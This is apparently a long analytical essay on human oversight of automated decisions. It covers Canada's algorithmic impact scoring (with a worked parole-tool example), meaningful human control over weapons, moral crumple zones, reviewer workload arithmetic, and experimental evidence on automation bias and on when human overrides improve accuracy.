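Whether a decision needs a human depends on what is at stake for the person affected, according to the dignity argument, and on how predictable or accurate the system is, according to the other two. Canada's government combines both kinds of consideration in a single score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that federal departments have developed or bought since April 2020. The latest revision dates from 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

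The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canadian Armed Forces are not among them because they don't meet the legal definition of a department. National security systems are also exempt, although the government advises departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

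Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is a questionnaire that awards points for each answer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring, which works as follows:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk. The points add up to the raw impact score, which can be at most 169.
2. It answers 41 questions about what it has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting outsiders, checking its data and keeping an audit trail. The mitigation score can be at most 77.
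3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which means 62 points or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, fixes the impact level.

In one Government of Canada assessment, which used an earlier version of the questionnaire, a raw score of 54 fell to 46 in this way.

The level determines how much human involvement the system needs. The wording below comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the 2025 revision. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at Levels I and II.

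| Level | Score | Impact | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% (up to about 42 points) | Little or none | The system may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% (up to about 84) | Moderate | As for Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% (up to about 127) | High | A person makes the final decision and reviews the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness | Deputy head, the department's top official |
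| IV | 76–100% | Very high | As for Level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Levels I and II therefore allow a loose form of supervised automation, and Levels III and IV require case-by-case approval. Level IV requires at least two expert reviews instead of one, but the person deciding an individual case has the same duties as at Level III. At every level, departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision. No score leads to a ban, so even a system with the maximum score could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it.

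### Scoring a parole tool

The Correctional Service of Canada's *Evaluation of Offender Case Management* (2026) describes how parole officers assess prisoners and make recommendations to those who decide on release. Suppose a department wants to give these officers a program that estimates how likely each prisoner is to reoffend. It could buy a machine-learning model that draws on interviews and psychological reports, or use a simple table of points based on six facts from the prison's own records. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are real.

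| Area | Maximum | Machine-learning model | Table of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 42 | 42 |
| Data | 55 | 30 | 20 |
| **Raw score** | **169** | **111 (66%, Level III)** | **91 (54%, Level III)** |
| **After the 15% deduction** | | **94 (56%, Level III)** | **77 (46%, Level II)** |

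The machine-learning model is at Level III with or without the deduction, so a person must make the final decision. The table of points also starts at Level III, but a department with enough safeguards could lower it to Level II. The directive would then allow the program to decide on release by itself, even though the prisoner has as much at stake as with the machine-learning model. Other laws might still reserve the decision for a parole board.

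Whether this result is acceptable depends on which moral argument one finds most convincing. A table of points is predictable, which weakens the responsibility argument, and the department's care over its data should help accuracy, but neither fact addresses the dignity argument. A rule-maker who accepts that argument would need to set a minimum level, for example by counting any decision about a person's liberty as at least Level III, whatever its score.

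The weights make such a minimum more important. The areas that describe the decision and its impact account for at most 60 of the 169 points, or 36%. A decision with the maximum score in both would still need about 25 points from the other areas to reach Level III. It would probably get many of them, since software that decides about people's liberty tends to use sensitive personal data. But the data area alone is worth more than the impact area, which is odd for a procedure used to decide when a person is needed.

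The instructions also tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. A department that doesn't know how a program it bought works could therefore get a lower score than one that has found out and reported the risks. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns more generally that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can create risks. Departments must publish the assessment, which gives some protection because outsiders can dispute the answers.

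### "Solely automated" or "materially influenced"

A system gets a score only if the rule applies to it. A rule-maker can limit the rule to solely automated decisions, which is the test in the EU's data protection law, or extend it to decisions that a machine has materially influenced. Canada's directive goes further and applies whenever a system gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation during the decision-making process, even if the officer makes the final decision.

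In a 2022 consultation on the directive, the Government of Canada acknowledged that the line between recommending a decision and making one was unclear and had caused confusion about which systems the directive covered. An example from Ropes & Gray, a law firm, shows why the line is hard to draw. A recruitment program scores 500 CVs overnight and gives a manager the ten with the highest scores. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten to an interview. It is debatable whether that glance was a human decision about the ten, and nobody looked at the other 490 CVs.

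The table compares the three tests. The last column assumes that a Canadian federal department runs the system.

| System | Solely automated? | Materially influenced? | Covered by Canada's directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German payment orders | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because the program checks only formal requirements |
| Risk score in a parole file | No, if the judge really decides | Yes, if it affects the judge's view | Yes |
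| CV program, rejected applicants | Yes, if nobody reads their CVs | Yes | Yes |
| AI summary that an officer reads before deciding on a benefit | No | Only if the summary affects the outcome | Yes |

The "solely automated" test is relatively easy to apply, but a department can escape the rule by having an official click "approve", unless a court or regulator is willing to examine what the official did. A token approval doesn't avoid the "materially influenced" test, but that test is harder to apply because someone has to prove what the official would have decided without the machine.

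Canada avoids that problem, because it is much easier to find out whether an officer saw a score than whether it changed her mind. But its approach also means that many fairly harmless systems need an assessment. The government limits this burden by excluding simple rule-following, such as enforcing a legal minimum age of 18, and by asking less of low-impact systems. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one low-impact system, under an earlier version of the directive, list no requirement for staff training or for approval before use.

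Broad coverage has a limited effect on decision-support systems. If a parole program only advises, an official already makes the final decision, so the department already meets that part of the Level III requirement. The 2024 draft adds a duty to review the output for accuracy and appropriateness, which could change how the official works.

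## What a person needs in order to control a decision

An official who must review a program's output for accuracy needs something to check it against, enough time to check it, and the power to reject it. Most of the thinking about these needs comes from the debate on weapons, where the subject is called meaningful human control.

### From a campaign phrase to a theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO that campaigns on weapons. In March 2013 the British government told parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine said that letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that somebody sets some of the parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. A bare promise of human control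 therefore rules out very little.

Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that control has to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

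*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for a Washington think tank, illustrates the same point with a thought experiment credited to Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon but knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

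In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre warned that this asked for too much, because commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult and nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and gets all her information from sensors and computers. They count her as in control because she understands the missile and judges whether this particular attack is lawful.

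Horowitz and Scharre's definition of human control has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. And engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively. The last component matters because much of an operator's control depends on work that other people did long before the attack. However, Horowitz and Scharre assumed that a usable definition must not rule out weapons that armies already use without controversy. Their definition therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks some of those weapons already have too little human control.

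Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started from a theory of moral responsibility instead. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour, yet be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions:

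- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "The system" includes the operators and their screens as well as the software.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

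A test for tracking is to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of a program that distinguishes photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow, which is in the background of most of the wolf photos. The program gives the right answers until it sees a husky in the snow, which it mistakes for a wolf. A good track record therefore doesn't prove that a system responds to the right things.

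### Applying the conditions to a weapon and a parole score

Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. She wants to destroy enemy tanks without killing civilians or soldiers who are surrendering. The munition recognises tanks by their shape and heat, so it responds to her reason for attacking. Varying the situation tests whether it also responds to her reasons for holding back. If it would still dive when a family is sheltering beside the tank, or when the crew is climbing out with raised hands, it fails the tracking condition in those situations.

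Engineers could give the weapon better sensors. The officer could also restrict it to places where the problem is unlikely to arise, such as uninhabited desert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. The restriction is only a partial answer here, since tank crews can surrender in a desert too.

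To meet the tracing condition, the officer would need to know, for example, that the munition sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks at dusk, and to realise that she will have to answer for what it hits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon because she has had too little training with it. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

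Suppose a judge receives a parole score based on a prisoner's age, previous convictions and home address. The prisoner has just completed a drug treatment programme, which the judge would consider important but the score doesn't reflect. The judge is part of the system too, so she and the software together still respond to the treatment if she reads the report on it and gives it weight, but not if she simply follows the score. The same software can therefore be under meaningful human control in one courtroom and not in another.

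The home address may play the same role in this program as the snow did in the earlier example. It could predict new convictions partly because the police patrol some streets more heavily than others. A judge can allow for this only if she knows that the formula includes the address. Tracing can fail here, much as it does with the munition, if the company's statistician knows that 30% of prisoners rated "high risk" reoffend but the judge assumes that "high" means more likely than not.

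The theory leaves open whose reasons the system should track, which could be those of the operator, the designers or the legislature. With the parole score, the legislature may want each prisoner assessed individually while the ministry wants shorter queues. So two people can accept both conditions and still disagree about whether the tool meets them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can respond perfectly to the immediate instruction and still fail to serve the wider purpose behind it.

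A decision can meet both conditions and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. She controls the weapon and is guilty of an unlawful attack. A rule on human control therefore has to supplement rules about what the person may decide.

### Seven conditions for a reviewer

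Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, so an inspector who visits a parole office or a command post needs more specific conditions to check. The accounts above yield seven.

| The reviewer needs | Why | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the machine's output | Without it she cannot notice that the output is wrong | Her written reasons only repeat the score, or her screen shows a marked target without the images behind it |
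| Time | She has to take in the information and think about it | Approvals follow each other within seconds, or speed up when the queue grows |
| Competence | She has to know the subject and the system's weaknesses | She cannot name a kind of case that the system tends to get wrong |
| Authority to refuse | Otherwise she only gives advice | A refusal needs a superior's signature, but an approval does not |
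| No penalty for refusing | She must be willing to use her authority | Managers count overrides against her, or overrides stop after a colleague gets a reprimand |
| A workable alternative | A refusal has to lead somewhere | Refused cases go back into the same program, or nobody remembers how to handle them by hand |
| A record | Others have to be able to check the decision and trace responsibility for it | The file contains her signature but not what she saw or which version of the software she used |

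Independent information can come from a machine. A pilot who fires beyond visual range relies on machines for all her information about the target, but she is better off if a second source, such as a radio identification signal, could contradict the radar. Two displays that draw on the same sensor count as one source. In a parole case, the judge needs the file itself, because a summary by the program that produced the score may leave out the same facts the score did.

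People can lose competence if the machine does most of the work. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a remedy from aviation, where airlines train pilots in how the automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally. Judges could similarly decide some of their cases without seeing the AI's score.

A person can be penalised for overriding a program even if nobody intends it. Suppose a parole officer releases a prisoner rated "high risk" and he commits a robbery. People will ask why she ignored the program. If the program had rated him "low risk", she could point to the rating in her defence. Following the program is therefore safer for her career, whatever the official policy. A rule can reduce this imbalance by requiring written reasons for agreeing with the rating as well as for overriding it.

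A reviewer may also have the authority to refuse but no good alternative. If a ship's defence system detects an incoming missile and the only options are to fire or be hit, the right to refuse gives the operator little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with such systems should check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to, and that designers should make this check possible. The designers of a parole program could, for example, keep a manual procedure in working order.

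The record lets an appeal court or an auditor find out whether the other six conditions were met. Unlike them, it gives the reviewer no extra control when she makes the decision.

### How many cases can a person review?

Time is the easiest of the seven conditions to check with arithmetic. Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts have a total of 4,800 minutes a day. They can spend 4.8 minutes on each case if they have to decide 1,000 a day, but only 28.8 seconds if they have to decide 10,000.

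A rule-maker can also start from a minimum review time and work out how many cases it allows. The maximum per shift is the number of reviewers times the minutes in a shift, divided by the minimum minutes per case.

| Minimum review time | Most cases ten reviewers can decide in a day | Reviewers needed for 1,000 cases | Reviewers needed for 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 9,600 | 2 | 11 |
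| 2 minutes | 2,400 | 5 | 42 |
| 5 minutes | 960 | 11 | 105 |
| 10 minutes | 480 | 21 | 209 |
| 20 minutes | 240 | 42 | 417 |

These figures are too optimistic, because nobody reviews cases for eight hours without a break. If breaks, meetings and paperwork take up a quarter of the day, ten reviewers have 3,600 minutes between them, or 3.6 minutes per case for 1,000 cases. If each case takes twenty minutes, they can decide 180. Reviewers also work less well when they are tired. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, note that drone pilots suffer from fatigue and cognitive overload despite being far from the battlefield, which slows their reactions and leads to mistakes.

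An average can also hide a shortage of time. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases are difficult and need an hour each. Those cases would take 3,000 of the 4,800 minutes, leaving about 1.9 minutes for each of the other 950. An office that reports an average of 4.8 minutes may be rushing through almost everything, or giving the difficult cases far less time than they need. An auditor should therefore ask for the times of individual reviews.

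One could set a minimum review time by measuring how long competent people take to decide similar cases without the program. If it takes fifteen minutes just to read a parole file, a four-minute approval shows that the reviewer didn't read all of it. A longer review doesn't prove that she did, because she could have left the file open while doing something else.

The rule also has to specify what happens to cases above the limit. For a weapon, the obvious answer is not to fire, although this may endanger the soldiers it was meant to protect. In parole, a prisoner whose case is undecided usually stays in prison. A limit on the number of parole reviews therefore needs an accompanying duty to hire enough reviewers, or it will harm the prisoners it is supposed to protect.

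### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who lacks these conditions may still take the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the technology. The operator gets more blame than they deserve, whereas a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame.

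One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they lacked independent information that could have shown them their mistake.

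In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane crashed less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure. Airbus had already recognised the problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

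Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope with the sudden handover, the only malfunction under the certification is the pilot's, even though research has long shown that people are bad at taking over in an emergency.

Her cases don't show how often moral crumple zones occur, and the operators in them were not blameless, especially the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove. But the driver was looking down, and the police said she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to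 endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber could have foreseen that a person with nothing to do for hours would stop paying attention.

In the 1980s, by contrast, the manufacturer took the blame when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. This is a good reason to keep detailed records and examine them before blaming anyone.

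One way to prevent moral crumple zones is to match responsibility to control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes this principle from Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who hold that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. An employer can give the person less responsibility or more control. Designers can increase control by showing operators the machine's actual state and not relying on them to take over at the last second. Managers can increase it by hiring enough reviewers and giving them practice. If a ministry gives each reviewer 28.8 seconds per case, the ministry should be responsible for the resulting mistakes.

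With fast weapons, even good design and staffing may not give the operator enough time. The alternative is to limit in advance what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Article 36 describes this as the usual justification for ship-mounted anti-missile systems and certain shells that find their own targets, since the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where or how long it is active. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a similar test for meaningful human control, based on time, geography and discernment.

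Limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time let a person make the main decision when there is time to think. An officer who restricts a weapon to incoming missiles within five kilometres of the ship for the next thirty minutes can first consult a chart of the shipping routes and a lawyer, so she can fairly be held responsible for that choice. But limits only help if they cover the situations that arise. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft. A restriction to "enemy aircraft" would not have prevented this, because the systems had misidentified them.

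Courts can set comparable limits. A justice ministry could allow a parole score only for certain offences, only in prisons where researchers have tested it, and only for two years before it needs retesting. The officials who set those limits would then share responsibility with the judges who use the score.

### Is the concept too vague for law?

Critics object that "meaningful" can mean almost anything. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" that appears to solve a problem it leaves open. Even supporters of requiring such control disagree about the content of the requirement, which *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, calls "far from settled". A state could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control and then declare that all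 its existing weapons comply.

Like "the loop", "meaningful human control" doesn't specify what the person must control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the weapon system, its critical functions and each individual attack as possible answers.

Vagueness alone doesn't disqualify a standard, since law often uses open-ended ones. Drivers must take reasonable care, and commanders must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. There is no formula for where "excessive" begins, yet armies write manuals on it and judges apply it. But "reasonable care" became usable because courts decided thousands of cases about it. A new standard for weapons would have few such cases, and the governments bound by it would also interpret it.

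A more convincing reply is that drafters can make the concept specific, as Cook, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, have set out to do. Researchers have also started to measure it in partly automated cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with data on their behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an earlier interview study with 103 Tesla users, which used tracking and tracing to find where drivers' expectations differed from what the car did. That study located failures but didn't produce a score for whether a car complied, and driving is very different from targeting weapons or deciding parole.

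Even a perfect definition of meaningful human control would leave some disagreement about its legal role. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some people see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war. Others want it as an additional requirement, so that a weapon without it would be illegal even if it could comply with all of those laws. A drafter has to choose between these positions.

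On its own, the phrase is too vague to enforce as a duty. It can still state the purpose of a rule whose other clauses set specific requirements, such as a minimum review time, access to the original file and a ban on counting overrides against staff. A court could then use that purpose to deal with evasions the drafter didn't foresee, such as an office keeping every file open for the required fifteen minutes while its reviewers do something else.

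## Testing whether human review improves decisions

Getting the required majority of overrides right is harder than it sounds, even for a reviewer with good information, enough time and full authority. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers reverse 30% of the wrong decisions, which fixes 30 errors, but they also reverse 5% of the 900 right ones, which adds 45. That leaves 115 errors, 15 more than without review.

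These reviewers have some ability to spot errors, since they are six times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. But right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

### The break-even condition

Call the system's error rate e. The catch rate c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reverse, and the false-override rate f is the share of right outputs that they reverse. Out of 1,000 decisions, reviewers repair 1,000 × e × c errors and add 1,000 × (1 − e) × f. The first number is larger than the second only if

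f < c × e / (1 − e)

In the example, the limit is 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 3.3%, so the reviewers could wrongly reverse 30 of the 900 correct outputs and break even. The table gives the limit for other combinations.

| System's error rate | Limit if reviewers catch 30% | Limit if they catch 60% | Limit if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
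| 20% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 12.9% | 25.7% | 38.6% |

The more accurate the system, the fewer mistakes reviewers can make before they do more harm than good. Solving the formula for the system's error rate shows that reviewers help only if the system errs in more than f / (c + f) of cases. For the reviewers in the example, this threshold is about 14%, so they would improve the decisions of a system that errs in 20% of cases but worsen those of one that errs in 10%.

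The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If correcting one error is worth introducing k others, the limit is k times as high. Suppose an operator can only veto attacks, and a rule-maker considers a wrongful attack ten times as bad as a missed lawful one. With a 10% error rate and a 30% catch rate, the operator could refuse just under a third of the lawful attacks and still do more good than harm. The rule-maker should set this weight before any test, because anyone who sets it afterwards may be tempted to choose one that makes the review look worthwhile.

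### People, machines and both together

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people using AI with people or AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average results in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the task was to choose among fixed options, as reviewers usually do, the 
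second difference was g = −0.27.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another with the same design, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are better at telling when to distrust the AI.

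Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI only. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only the 171 comparisons that included AI working alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

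Some findings did change. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the older experiments, but in the newer ones they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Dividing a task between the person and the AI, which only three of the older experiments had tried, was also associated with better results. These are correlations across very different studies, but they suggest that parole software might do more good by assembling a prisoner's record than by giving the judge a finished answer to approve.

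The right comparison depends on what the law allows. If a judge must make the decision, the test is whether she decides better with the program than without it, and the evidence on that is encouraging. If the machine could lawfully act alone, as a gun that shoots down incoming shells might, then involving a person who makes it less accurate needs some other justification.

### Automation bias

People often reduce accuracy by overriding a machine when it is right. A better-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead people to act on a bad instruction or to do nothing because no alarm went off. The Straits Times mentions students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive into an object.

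Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how far people rely on AI in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually got a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

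When a suggestion came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow an AI's suggestion, which is a reason to be wary of one-hour training courses. But not every switch reflects automation bias, because the suggestion was often right.

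Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the suggestion against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to the public.

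Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career and had lived through three more years of public exposure to AI. They were also better at the task from the start, answering 77% of the practice questions correctly compared with 52% for the comparison group, although the estimates adjust for this.

The same experiment shows how easy it is to miscount overrides. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. But the researchers assigned correct advice at random, so only about half of the trials can have included it. Participants would therefore have rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions, which is hard to believe. The count appears to include everyone who kept their initial answer, even those who already agreed with the AI.

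Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept the identification.

They also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This worsens the problem in the table above. As a system improves, it takes fewer false overrides for review to make decisions worse overall, and reviewers probably also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

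### Checking a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. Their 2026 paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

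In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was not. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access also raised confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. The chatbot used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but its age matters little here because the researchers controlled its accuracy.

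In the third experiment, some participants got a small payment for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they had been right. Compared with the other participants, they overrode the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often and its right answers less often. The last column of the table applies the break-even formula to these results.

| Group | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Overrides reduce errors if the chatbot errs in more than |
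|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 27% of cases |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 38% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 16% |

These thresholds are somewhat too low because participants typed in their own answers and could replace a wrong answer with another wrong one. Across the three experiments, this happened in about a quarter of the cases where they overrode a wrong answer. Even so, payment and feedback together clearly made people better at telling good advice from bad. Parole officers can't get such feedback on prisoners who stay in prison.

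The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per question. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without a limit, but they were worse at finding the right answer themselves. About 6% rejected a wrong answer and got the question right, some 12 percentage points fewer than without the limit. An auditor who looked only at how often people overrode the chatbot would have missed most of this effect.

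Sometimes the right response to a machine's output is to admit that one can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline questions about obscure visual details in films, and the AI almost always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with access to it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 points.

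Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants gained or lost ten cents per question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2% without stakes. People with the same stakes but no AI declined 41% of the time. The advice had about as strong an effect when it appeared unrequested, as a risk score does in a parole file.

Answering film trivia differs greatly from deciding parole, and newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Still, the result is a good reason to give reviewers a third option besides "approve" and "reject". A drone operator who can't tell a tank from a tractor should be able to record that, and the rules should prevent the weapon from firing in that case.

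### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's public policy school, surveyed 41 policies that require human review in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Drawing on earlier research, he argued that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing a wrong output and correcting it. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a doubtful program on the promise that an official will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the harm. Elish's moral crumple zone describes who takes the blame after an accident, whereas Green's argument also covers how the program gets approved.

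More recently, Green has pointed to working conditions. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he gives the example of people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts. They have many cases and tight schedules, and they may not be good at judging such bans.

His alternative is to make institutions responsible for oversight. An earlier version of the article, Green (2021), proposes two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Canada's directive partly does this by requiring departments to publish an impact assessment. But whether a person makes the final decision depends on the system's score, not on evidence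 that people can catch its errors.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee a machine isn't fixed. Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers, and the West Point cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. This only slightly weakens the claim that people can't oversee machines, because even the paid participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often than not.

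Anyone who accepts the dignity argument can also object that a judge should consider each prisoner's case even if her review adds a few errors. Green could answer that a judge who accepts nearly every score isn't really considering the case, so the prisoner gets neither accuracy nor individual consideration.

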